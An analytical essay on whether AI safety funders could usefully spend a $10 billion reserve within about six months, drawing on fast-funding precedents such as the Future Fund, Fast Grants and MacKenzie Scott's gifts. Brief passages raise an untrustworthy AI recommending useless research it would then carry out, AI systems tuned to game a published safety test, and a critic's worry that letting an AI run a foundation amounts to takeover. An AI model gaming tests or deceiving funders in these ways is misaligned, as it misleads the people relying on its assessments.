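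Buhl suggested lowering the standard of investigation instead, since Coefficient's grantmakers spend a fair amount of time forming their own detailed views on each grant. Hazell replied that AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year before. Cotra once gave $25 million through a single, carefully designed call for tests of AI agents, and acknowledged that with less effort per grant, Cotra might have funded twice as much across ten areas. But detailed study also let Cotra work with researchers to improve their ideas. In the emergency after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, Cotra moved much faster, making about 50 grants in six weeks, but could not look into any of them deeply.

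How thoroughly a funder can investigate each grant depends on how large its grants are. The next table divides $10 billion into equal grants and shares them among 50 grantmakers.

| Size of each grant | Number of grants | Grants per person in six months |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 5,000 | 100 |
| $10 million | 1,000 | 20 |
| $50 million | 200 | 4 |
| $160 million | 63 | 1 or 2 |

If grants are $2 million each, each grantmaker has less than two days per decision. If they are $160 million each, the size of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, one grantmaker could spend three months on each decision. The shortage of grantmakers is therefore severe if the reserve pays for many small projects, but it could almost disappear if the reserve backs a few dozen very large ones, provided that a few dozen recipients can each use that much money.

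### Moving more money with the same staff

Every way of saving grantmakers' time gives up some of the judgement that they would have supplied.

**Larger grants to known organisations.** Legal and administrative work grows with the number of grants, whatever their size, so a funder saves time by giving more to organisations it already knows. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Kairos, which helps people start careers in AI safety, received $50 million for two years. Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million. These four grants total about as much as Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

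A renewal relies on the recipient's record, and a team that used $10 million well may not know what to do with $70 million. Newcomers with better ideas may also get less attention. Only part of such a grant would be spent in a short window. If Redwood spends its grant evenly, it will use about $18 million in six months. A funder that made only two-year grants would have to commit $40 billion for $10 billion to be spent within six months. Shorter grants with large computing budgets would work better.

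Donors can also rely on evaluators outside their own staff. Many already use Coefficient Giving, whose *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, more than double the previous amount. This sends more money through the same few people, while Lightcone Commons tries to add new evaluators. Its evaluators can recommend any organisation, including those that have not applied. Donors see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing any money, then decide how much to entrust to each evaluator. If two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round, so a donor giving $30 million pays three times as much towards it as one giving $10 million.

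The evaluators receive 2% of what donors entrust to them and the platform takes another 3%, so moving $10 billion this way would cost $500 million, which might be a fair price for speed. But the team's earlier systems have distributed only a little over $100 million, about 1% of $10 billion. Donors also have to judge the evaluators instead of forming their own view of each grant, and paying evaluators a share of the money gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like. Funders in other fields add capacity by using part-time outside reviewers, but in AI safety many of the people who know enough to review a proposal work with the applicants or compete with them.

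**Paying for results.** With a prize, a funder pays whoever achieves a result it has described. An advance market commitment is a legally binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist, if it meets set requirements. With either, the funder doesn't have to choose recipients and pays nothing if everyone fails. The Center for Global Development gives the example of a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, launched in 2009 and backed by five governments and the Gates Foundation. By 2020 these vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

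Only a handful of such commitments have followed, because they are expensive and slow to design and few institutions can run them. CGD describes $10 billion to $12 billion of further schemes, almost all designed but not yet funded, for products such as vaccines and antiviral drugs. None concerns AI safety, so a funder that wanted to use one during the window would have to start designing it well before the window opened.

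The funder also has to define success in advance. That is possible for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, or for finding a serious flaw in a particular AI system. It is much harder for a method that makes powerful AI trustworthy, and a large prize for passing a published safety test would attract systems tuned to pass that test. Contestants must pay for their work before they know whether they will win, which favours companies and teams that already have money and chips.

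AI systems could read applications, check budgets, compare proposals with earlier research and draft the case for or against a grant. If they did this well, 50 grantmakers could handle far more decisions, which would ease the shortage of grantmakers at about the time the reserve needed spending. This would fail in Cotra's harder case, in which AI is good at safety research but unreliable at grantmaking. Applicants also have strong incentives to oversell themselves and will have AI to help, so grantmakers will learn less from a well-written proposal about the people behind it than they do now. Much of a grantmaker's value comes from knowing those people and whether they do what they say.

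When a grant pays for AI labour, an untrustworthy AI could recommend useless research as well as carry it out. If the same model did both jobs, its assessment would be no safeguard. Funders could test how well AI systems judge grants now, using old applications whose results are known. AI would probably be easiest to trust with renewals, where funders can check a team's record, and hardest to trust with a new team's request for $100 million.

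## What happened when funders gave money away quickly

The emergency in which Cotra made about 50 grants in six weeks began when another fast funder, the Future Fund, collapsed. The crypto exchange FTX had launched the fund in late February 2022 to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, the fund pledged to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Its own progress report lists 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, made by mid-June. AI projects received $20 million of this.

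### The Future Fund and its regrantors

The fund's staff tried three ways of choosing recipients.

| Method | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff found the project themselves | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |

Regranting means letting people outside the fund choose where some of its money goes. More than 100 regrantors received budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Fund staff checked their recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended paying the student to work on biosecurity. The fund agreed within 24 hours, in time for the student to choose the grant over a pending offer from a law firm.

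Staff liked regranting best. It took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call, and they thought they would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects it funded. They also thought they would probably have approved about 80% of the money without deferring to the regrantors. This is mildly reassuring about the quality of the grants, although it may only show that the fund picked regrantors who shared its tastes.

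More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. At the whole group's average pace, a funder would need roughly 19,000 regrantors to spend $10 billion in six months. Larger budgets would reduce that number, but each regrantor's mistakes would cost more.

More than 1,700 people applied during the three-week open call, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Staff decided on most applications within about two weeks, but the work took twice as long as they had hoped because they spent so long debating borderline cases. They had wanted to attract new founders with projects that could grow very large, but most of the good applications came from people already in the field. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at the outset, while the fund preferred projects that started small and grew once they showed some success. That approach would be hard to fit into a few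 months. One commenter doubted that three weeks was long enough for people with full-time jobs and no links to the field to work out a good proposal.

More than half the money went to the 25 projects that staff had found themselves. That included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, itself a grantmaker, and about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Across all three methods, 41 grants of at least $500,000 made up $109 million of the total, while the 119 smallest grants came to $2 million.

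The fund's own staff made these judgements of quality less than four months after the launch. The fund planned to review the regranting programme more systematically in October. It had partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, so a later study could have compared the two groups. Another commenter suggested comparing projects that narrowly won funding with projects that narrowly missed it. But FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's team resigned.

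Some grantees never received the money they expected, and others feared they would have to pay back what they had received. One commenter on a later essay, *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, recalled that some organisations returned the money voluntarily and others repaid it in settlements. Slower grantmaking would not have prevented the fraud at FTX, but fewer people would have been relying on the fund when it failed.

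The same essay recalls another worry from 2022, this one more about easy money. In April the writer CitizenTen described people who boasted of winning grants by pretending to care about a cause, and online groups devoted to gaming applications. These were anecdotes, and the Future Fund's staff thought few of their regrants looked wasteful. But the staff were judging people who had only just received the money, so they might not yet have found out about any who had misled them.

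### Replacing the lost grants

Hundreds of people had been counting on money from the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for applications from people who had never received the money, and from people who had received it but wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors or depositors. Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2016 without making a grant, but knew technical safety research well and joined the effort because the organisation needed more people.

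Fifty grants in six weeks is about eight a week. At that rate one person could make more than 200 in six months. Spending a $10 billion reserve in grants of $10 million would take 1,000 grants, or 20 for each of 50 grantmakers, which is about a tenth as many per person. So one person can decide fast enough, at least when the decisions are simple. These were probably simpler than most, since the Future Fund had already selected the applicants and many of them only wanted to carry on with their plans. At least some of the sums were also small, since Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 in total on the part of the response that helped individuals with career changes.

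Cotra's account in the 80,000 Hours interview suggests that the hurried grants may have been vetted almost as thoroughly as usual. Open Philanthropy had based most of its technical safety grants between 2015 and 2022 on simple signs, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. Cotra found this unsatisfying and wanted to be able to explain how each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover. When Cotra took over the technical safety grants a year later, the compromise was to decide quickly on renewals and on people the team knew, and to keep the slow, careful method for one new programme.

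### Fast Grants and the six-month limit

Fast Grants is a closer match for a window of a few months, because its founders wanted research that would be useful within six months. According to *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (Stiffman, 2023), Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen agreed in March 2020 that the US government was too slow to fund COVID-19 research. They and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched Fast Grants ten days after having the idea. Donors including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg gave more than $50 million.

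Fast Grants had four part-time staff and 20 outside reviewers, according to Asparouhova (2023), who studied new ways of funding science. Applicants could fill in the form in half an hour. At least three reviewers, all early-career researchers, read each application, and strong support from one or two of them was enough. *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), a news article in Nature, reports more than 6,000 proposals, so each reviewer must have read about 900 on average.

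Asparouhova calls this a champion model because it relies on one reviewer's enthusiasm rather than the agreement sought in ordinary peer review. It is quick and lets unusual ideas through. It suits small grants better than large ones, because a funder can afford many failures at $200,000 each but very few at $200 million.

In its first round, Fast Grants made more than 130 awards, deciding on each application within 48 hours. By the end of 2020, it had made 260 awards worth about $50 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* says that scientists wait about 8 to 20 months for a major grant from the NIH, the main US funder of medical research.

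Fast Grants' rules on who could apply made quick decisions easier. According to its *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, applicants had to run a research group at an academic institution and already be working on something that could help within six months. Reviewers therefore did not have to judge whether an applicant could build a team, and the work could speed up as soon as the money arrived. Recipients could spend the money as they liked on COVID-19 research and had to send only a short monthly update.

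When the founders opened a second round in July, they gave themselves 14 days for each decision. Many of the obvious projects were already under way, and they thought that closer study of the rest would often be worthwhile. The easiest decisions had run out after about three months and had used only part of the $50 million, even though the field was far larger than AI safety.

The founders later asked recipients what difference the grants had made. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) quotes results in which 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The Audacious Project, one of the scheme's donors, had predicted larger time savings in *Fast Grants*, of as much as six to nine months.

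Only about 80 of the 260 recipients answered, and they had reason to speak well of a funder that had just paid them. Their answers are also better evidence of whether the money was needed than of whether the research was good. Shahar Avin, a philosopher at Cambridge, asked in the Nature article whether the results were as good as those from slower funding.

Some of the grants were clearly useful. Yale researchers used one to develop SalivaDirect, a successful saliva test for COVID-19, after failing to get money quickly enough from the university's School of Public Health. Other grants, such as one for Caltech's work on a vaccine against all coronaviruses, were unlikely to succeed and could not have done so within six months.

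Asparouhova, who once received a grant from the programme that ran Fast Grants, interviewed recipients of several such schemes and found that they were delighted. Their main complaint was that the grants were small, so they had to think about their next source of money almost as soon as the first grant arrived. Collison's next large project, the Arc Institute, funds scientists for eight years at a time.

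### Fast payment and slow results

Paying quickly lets research start sooner, but the research itself can still take years. In the second week of April 2020, scientists registered 179 clinical trials of ways to treat or prevent COVID-19. Only a few produced publishable results in the following 12 months, according to *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*. Researchers have to recruit patients and then wait to see what happens to them, however quickly the money comes. Research on software doesn't involve that wait, so AI safety may do better, but people will still need time to check what AI systems produce.

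The rush to study COVID-19 may also have displaced other research. The same paper found that publications on trials closely related to the disease roughly doubled, while publications on the least related trials fell by 24%. The fall was not statistically significant in one of the paper's two analyses, and lockdowns would have interrupted many trials anyway. The risk of displacing other work is probably greater in AI safety, because the field has far fewer researchers to move from one problem to another.

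Scientists also published faster, and some of what they published was wrong. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* describes how the media picked up flawed studies of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, from preprints (papers posted online before other experts have reviewed them). Fast Grants required recipients to post preprints so others could use their findings sooner.

Research funded quickly can still be rigorous. One Fast Grant paid for a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of hydroxychloroquine, the kind of study that can correct mistakes of this sort. Good results can also spread quickly. The British RECOVERY trial's finding that the steroid dexamethasone worked against COVID-19 was clear, and officials were ready to act on it. The UK's chief medical officers recommended the drug four hours after the result was announced.

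The best figure on the quality of fast grants comes from before the pandemic. The US National Science Foundation used to run a programme of small, quick grants for exploratory research. A 2013 evaluation by Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander, summarised by the Good Science Project, found that one grant in ten led to transformative results. The Good Science Project is not a neutral source, since it campaigns for faster science funding and its largest donors are Collison and his brother. Judging whether speed did any harm would also require the success rate of the foundation's ordinary grants. One success in ten is a good return on small exploratory grants, but a funder making a few dozen grants of $160 million each might not be able to accept the same odds.

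### Scott's gifts and the spending that follows

MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon shares, had given away $19.2 billion in about five years by February 2025, far more than either of these funds. MarketBeat's *MacKenzie Scott's Nearly $20 Billion in Donations Has Had a 'Transformative Effect'* reports more than 2,450 nonprofit recipients and a median gift of $5 million. The money surprised hundreds of them. According to the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), which studies donors, the gifts have few reporting requirements and no spending deadline. Scott therefore saves the time other funders spend negotiating budgets and milestones.

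Many foundation leaders expected the recipients of MacKenzie Scott's donations to struggle with so much money. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) studied for three years whether they did. Fortune (2022) reports that 277 of more than 700 nonprofits replied to CEP's first survey. Nearly 90% of those said the gift was the largest unrestricted donation they had ever received, and 98% were using it to improve existing programmes and start new ones. CEP sent a second survey to 1,545 recipients, and those who replied reported few problems, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds* (2023).

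*Breaking the Mold*, CEP's final report (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), draws on surveys of 813 recipients and 243 foundation leaders, and compares the recipients' tax filings with those of similar organisations that had received nothing from Scott. It is the strongest evaluation of any of these cases because it does not rely only on recipients' opinions. CEP concluded that such gifts can make nonprofits financially stronger, improve their programmes and reduce burnout among their leaders, but foundation leaders had mixed views.

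The main remaining fear is a "funding cliff", in which an organisation uses one large gift to grow and cannot replace the money once it is spent. Fortune (2025) reports that the feared harms had not appeared, "at least not yet", and quotes CEP's warning that the full effects could take decades to understand.

For a reserve, the lack of a spending deadline matters more than the funding cliff. Scott finishes spending when the gift arrives, but the recipient may take years to use it, and that freedom partly explains CEP's finding that nonprofits coped well. Nobody has tested whether they would have coped if they had needed to spend the money usefully within six months.

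### What made speed possible, and what it cost

The next table shows how much each funder would have paid out in six months at its average rate.

| Funder | Total | Period | Six months at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | $50 million | April to December 2020 | $34 million |
| Future Fund | $132 million | Late February to mid-June 2022 | $230 million |
| MacKenzie Scott | $19.2 billion | About five years to early 2025 | $1.9 billion |

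Even Scott's rate is less than a fifth of what a funder would need to spend $10 billion in six months. Fast Grants made decisions fastest but moved the least money, because its grants were so small. Grant size and the number of good recipients affected the totals much more than decision speed did.

Most of the money went to people and organisations that were already at work. Fast Grants required this, and Scott gave to nonprofits that had existing programmes to expand. Cotra's applicants had already persuaded one funder. The Future Fund's open call, the most direct attempt to attract new founders, disappointed the staff who ran it. Regrantors did find new projects, though mostly small ones.

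Funders also saved time by relying on the judgement of regrantors and early-career reviewers, who could recognise good work in their own fields faster than central staff could. This depended on finding enough people who had the right knowledge and did not stand to gain from their own recommendations, and on those people using the budgets they received.

A narrow goal helped Fast Grants in particular. Its reviewers could ask whether a project would help against one disease within six months, and results would soon show whether a test or drug worked. The donors behind the pneumococcal vaccine commitment had an even narrower goal, because they were paying for a single kind of product.

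The problems caused by speed usually appeared later, and many of them fell on recipients. Scientists with small, quick grants soon had to look for more money, and the Future Fund's grantees had built plans around a single donor who failed. Funders also learned less than they could have about which of their grants were good choices. Apart from CEP's use of tax filings, the evidence comes mainly from funders judging their own grants or from recipients describing money they were glad to get. There is little sign in it that quick grants were much worse than slow ones, but a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

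Scott could give away billions without overwhelming the recipients partly because there were so many of them. Abramovitch's figures imply that AI safety has only about 140 organisations. Giving each $5 million would use $700 million, or 7% of a $10 billion reserve.

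## Finding organisations able to take the money

To place the other 93%, a funder would need many more organisations, or organisations that can each use far more than $5 million. The field is growing, but not by much in a few months. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 600 people doing technical safety work in September 2025 and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The number of technical staff was growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would rise by only 10% in six months and take more than three and a half years to double.

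The count is rough. The analyst estimated most staff numbers from organisations' websites, and Apart Research appears in the list twice. The count also leaves out people who study safety at organisations with a different main purpose, and these people may now be the majority. By one informal tally, only 150 of the 954 AI safety papers published so far in 2026 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. That gap is large, although the tally is imprecise about what counts as safety because an AI system sorted the papers from their titles and abstracts.

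The table shows when some possible recipients started and how many safety staff the analysis found at each.

| Kind of recipient | Example | Started | Staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | METR | 2023 | 31 |
| Nonprofit | Redwood Research | 2021 | 10 |
| University group | Stanford Center for AI Safety | 2018 | 20 |
| Company | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models | 2024 | 29 |
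| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | 75 |
| Team inside an AI company | Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |

Goodfire, funded by investors, and the UK institute, funded by a government, grew fastest. Even the UK institute needed about two years to reach 75 people.

### What holds nonprofits back

MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research, is one of the field's successes, but it still took years to grow. It began as a student side project at Stanford and received its first grant, $250,000 from Open Philanthropy, in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each. Cohort size has doubled roughly every 19 months since that first grant.

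People disagree about whether quality kept up. In the essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, one of MATS's leaders said that the programme had raised its standard every year. Its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and fellows' coding scores and mentors' ratings had improved. A critic replied in the comments that the typical fellow had been getting worse, and that a low acceptance rate mostly reflects how many people now apply. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts remembered more impressive people in the earlier one, but also more very weak ones. Both sides could be right if MATS has become better at finding programmers while a smaller share of its fellows think hard about strategy. That would be a drawback for a funder who plans to pay for AI systems to do the programming and needs people to decide what those systems should work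 on.

The field has plenty of beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring, projected that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships this year, about twice the field's total staff in the 2025 count. Organisations have too few experienced researchers to supervise most of these people, so they choose those who can already work alone. Research managers are especially hard to find, although a good one need not be a great researcher.

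Senior operations staff are also scarce. A head of operations runs hiring, contracts and finance, and an organisation without one may be unable to add researchers even when it has the money. According to the review, the people available tend to be juniors who care about AI safety or experienced managers who don't. Security specialists are in short supply too, and very few programmes train them. That shortage would matter more in the window, when a recipient might hold unpublished research on dangerous systems or have special access to a company's models.

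A grant can still be large relative to the recipient's staff. Kairos had three employees until the spring of 2026 and has $50 million to spend over two years. Redwood's latest grant is at least $3.5 million a year for each of the ten staff counted in 2025, though Redwood has probably hired since. Sums like these make sense if the recipient hires quickly, passes money on to others, or buys a lot of computing power.

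Some of the slow growth was also deliberate. The MATS leader complains that grantmakers sometimes held young organisations back, partly because of an influential 2022 memo warning that mass recruitment would dilute the field. Past growth rates may therefore understate how fast nonprofits could expand if funders encouraged them to.

### New organisations and the shortage of founders

If existing organisations can't take more money, a funder could pay for new ones. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an older essay by a founder of Apollo Research, argued that existing groups were growing too slowly to absorb the talented people who wanted to join. The leader of MATS says the field is limited mainly by a shortage of founders and training programmes. In this view, AI safety attracts cautious people and gives researchers the most status, so potential founders have little reason to take the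 risk of starting an organisation.

Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already take in a great many people, so the field does not need founders just to grow. Another, who wanted more good founders, thought that people should usually work in the field before starting something, because founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor and may get no clear sign when those judgements are wrong. This commenter struggled to think of a safety organisation that had done well without at least one highly experienced co-founder, though someone else asked whether Apollo had had one.

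If new organisations need experienced leaders, they will have to recruit from the same small group of senior people that existing ones need. Starting twenty in a month would then take leaders away from teams already doing useful work.

Nobody has good data on the shortage. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotes, and its guess is that the number of AI safety organisations founded each year is in the low tens, of which perhaps a few have much effect. If 30 are founded a year, about 15 would start in six months. Giving each of them $10 million would use $150 million, slightly less than Coefficient gave Resolution.

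New organisations would also spend part of the window on administration. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations*, by someone who spent 12 years setting up nonprofits in other fields, lists the usual first-year problems as governance, basic systems, coordination and the order of hiring. A fiscal sponsor, meaning an established charity that receives money and employs people on a project's behalf, can remove some of the legal delay, but it cannot supply the project's leader.

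### Universities, companies and governments

Universities already have lawyers, payrolls and buildings. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said in the discussion published by Asterisk that they could absorb $100 million or $1 billion relatively quickly. But he was talking about philanthropy in general, and a university can absorb $1 billion by adding it to its endowment. The 2025 analysis lists about 15 active university groups working on technical safety, with around 130 people in total. New professorships would take too long to fill. The many researchers who publish on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation are a better prospect. They already have students and laboratories, and could start using a computing grant as soon as they had a suitable project.

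Companies can hire fast, but a private foundation cannot give them money without conditions. US tax law lets it pay a company for charitable work if it checks the company first, restricts the money to that work in a written agreement, and collects reports on the spending. A funder could agree these terms with companies in advance. Commenters on *AI safety undervalues founders* said that few ideas attractive to investors do much for safety, and one expected young founders to end up building training tasks and selling them to the large AI companies. Restricting a grant to published safety research would at least keep the work it funds focused on safety.

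Government institutes have authority that nonprofits lack, but they are poor places to put private money quickly. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has said that the US and UK institutes struggle to keep staff, The Next Web reports. Some government jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, and US federal agencies need legal authority to accept gifts. Berger also called guardrails for AI a natural role for philanthropy because government will not move as fast (Semafor, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). On that view, funders should pay for outside research that the institutes can use, which also avoids government pay scales and clearances.

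### AI companies and donors with a stake in them

Safety teams inside the AI companies could probably expand fastest. They have the newest models, many chips, and colleagues who already know how to train AI systems. The MATS leader estimates that the leading companies have grown two- or threefold a year. Anthropic is moving 100 or more staff to safety work, which is about a sixth of the number of technical safety staff in the 2025 count.

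Yet these teams have the weakest claim on donations. After its listing, Anthropic can easily pay for its own safety research, and a gift might only replace money it would have spent anyway. A donor could insist that the company raise its spending above an agreed baseline, but outsiders would struggle to check what it had planned to spend. The company would also control which results it published.

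The opposite problem arises when AI money goes to organisations that scrutinise AI companies. Almost all of the roughly $470 billion in the new charitable pools comes from OpenAI or Anthropic shares. METR, for example, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation and remain a credible judge of OpenAI's models. Donations from Anthropic's founders would raise the same doubt about its work on Anthropic. The conflict can arise without any pressure from the donor, because an evaluator that depends on one company's shares has reason to worry about publishing findings that lower their price.

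This reduces how much money the field can absorb, because some of the groups best prepared to use it cannot accept it from the donors who have most of it. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode from July 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson consider donors irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. They had in mind donors whose values might change over time, but the arrangement would be a partial remedy here too, because it would stop a donor from punishing a critical evaluator. The foundation would also need to sell its AI shares, or its wealth would still depend on the companies being evaluated.

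### A forecast of how much the field could use

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) presents a model that compares the money likely to reach AI safety each year with the amount the field could use responsibly. The model starts with the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then subtracts what they cannot yet sell, what they would hold back each year and what they would give to other causes. In the base case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035.

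The field can use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 funding. About $20 billion goes unused between 2028 and 2032. Capacity catches up with funding in 2033 and reaches $14.86 billion a year by 2035, more than twice what donors are offering.

Those results depend on how fast capacity grows. Chuzeville's post describes capacity as adjusted for talent and gives its level in certain years, but no formula. The figures for 2028 and 2035 imply average growth of 49% a year. Growth must be faster at the start, because a steady 49% would leave about $22 billion unused, not $20 billion. The model assumes much faster growth than the 21% a year recorded for technical staff, or the 25% a year the MATS leader gives for the supply of working researchers. The assumption is not absurd, because spending can grow faster than staff if each person uses more computing power.

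The next table shows how long capacity would take to reach $6.84 billion a year if it grew steadily from 2028.

| Capacity in 2028 | Growth a year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| $0.92 billion | 49% | 5.0 |
| $0.92 billion | 25% | 9.0 |
| $0.92 billion | 21% | 10.5 |
| $0.92 billion | 100% | 2.9 |
| $2 billion | 49% | 3.1 |

The starting figure may well be too low, because it implies that the field could responsibly use less money in 2028 than it spent in 2026. Nonprofits were already spending roughly $1 billion a year on safety by 2026, and Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone. Chuzeville's strict definition of AI safety explains some of the difference, and a commitment does not prove that the recipient can use the money well, but the lower figure for 2028 still needs an explanation.

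Share prices have much less effect on how much work gets done. The model uses a value of $78.3 billion for the Anthropic founders' pool. Raising that to the $112 billion their pledge was worth at the November offer price would add about $1.6 billion a year to the funding but would not increase the $0.92 billion that the field can use.

Over six months, $0.92 billion a year comes to $460 million, less than 5% of a $10 billion reserve. But that figure applies to a field that grows mainly by adding people. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, capacity might grow as suddenly as funding.

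### Whether AI workers would remove the hiring limit

MacAskill and Davidson argue in the Forethought episode that donors should spend most of their money during the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI. One reason they give is that AI workers able to replace human ones would remove the hiring limit. Cotra's point about buying more inference instead of recruiting researchers would then apply to every job in an organisation. If AI could also manage the work and keep the accounts, an organisation's growth would depend on money and chips.

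This works only if the replacement is nearly complete. If AI does nine-tenths of everyone's job, the existing staff can produce ten times as much, but the organisation has to hire again to grow further. Tenfold growth would be large by the field's standards, but it might not be enough to absorb a large reserve. If the 600 technical staff in the 2025 count had to spend $10 billion on AI labour in six months, each would direct about $2.8 million of work a month.

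So far, AI seems to have changed who organisations want to hire more than it has reduced their need for people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that recent progress has shifted demand towards senior researchers and may keep lowering the need for juniors. This is consistent with AI doing tasks that organisations used to give to beginners. The shift makes the shortage of experienced people worse until AI can do their work too.

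MacAskill also worries that the whole argument may fail because scaling philanthropy may depend on learning from a series of real events, which extra thinking cannot speed up. For example, a funder has to see what a recipient does with one grant before knowing whether to give ten times as much.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, Manifund, 2026) argues that new organisations need time to work out what to do, build trust among their staff, and gain legitimacy with outsiders. It adds that donors need practice too, and can improve only by looking back at earlier grants. MacAskill partly agrees, and thinks the best spending now may be whatever lets a donor give more, and faster, later. Carol N replies that ordinary grants already do that, because they create the organisations that will need the money.

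The time needed to run a cohort and see how the fellows turn out could limit how fast MATS grows. Its cohorts took about 19 months to double in size. Even if AI made all the planning, selection and administration instantaneous, MATS could double within six months only if that waiting had made up less than a third of the 19 months.

The need to learn step by step is a more serious problem for some kinds of work than for others. A team that tests methods for controlling AI systems can get experimental results in hours or days, so it could go through many rounds of learning in six months, whereas a group trying to change a law has to wait for legislators. The problem may be tolerable if the reserve goes mainly to technical research, but the funder would still have to learn step by step which teams can handle large budgets.

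Carol N also objects that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. This objection is strongest against MacAskill's suggestion that a donor could let an AI believed to be aligned run a foundation. An organisation that uses AI for research and keeps people in charge of its money gives up much less control, but it also keeps some of the human limits that MacAskill hoped to remove.

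By late 2026, AI systems could probably do most of a safety team's programming, run its routine experiments, and write first drafts of its papers, budgets and contracts. Finance and legal work look fairly easy to hand over, with a person approving the result. Safety organisations already hire people from outside the field for those jobs, because the work requires little knowledge of AI safety.

Choosing people is harder. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that staff at fellowship programmes were very sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except to reject the most obvious mismatches. The human standard that AI would have to match is not high, since even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well. But programme managers and people who build the field rely on knowing who is dependable and which projects have quietly failed. Much of this is not written down, so an AI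 system cannot learn it from documents.

People still have to choose the research direction, take legal responsibility for the money, and win the trust of companies and officials. Redwood and METR sent people to OpenAI's premises in July, which an organisation staffed almost entirely by AI could not have done.

The number of people in these jobs need not grow as fast as the research. A director can sign a computing contract for $100 million about as quickly as one for $1 million. An existing team with a good leader, a head of operations and secure systems could therefore take much more money without hiring many people, if it has research worth running at that scale. A new organisation would need to put all three in place first, however many AI workers it could afford.

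## Buying computing power at short notice

A safety team with a $100 million computing budget still has to find chips to run its work on. It can buy and house GPUs, reserve a cluster for a fixed term, rent chips by the hour, or pay for API use, where the AI company provides the chips. For the first three options, the team needs a model that it is allowed to run itself, which may not be the best one available.

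Nvidia makes most of the chips such a team would want. The H100 and H200 are from its older Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 are from the newer Blackwell generation. The GB300 combines B300s with Nvidia's own CPUs in racks of 72 GPUs.

### Four ways to buy

During a shortage, manufacturers often sell GPUs before making them, so the buyer is mostly paying for a place in a queue. *The challenges of sourcing GPUs as AI demand surges*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says distributors may ask for binding orders, deposits and minimum volumes, and charge penalties for cancelling. They tend to serve existing customers, very large companies and buyers with multi-year commitments first, and many leave the final price open until close to delivery. Nvidia has told customers to expect some of its main systems to cost over 15% more from the start of 2027, according to *AI infrastructure supply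 and demand* (2026), a review of disclosures by 42 companies in the industry.

Housing the chips may be harder than getting them. The same review put the vacancy rate in North American data centres at about 1% in August, and the median wait from requesting a grid connection to operation at 61 months. A funder who started a new data centre when the window opened would wait about five years for electricity, so using chips bought at short notice would require finding space in an existing data centre.

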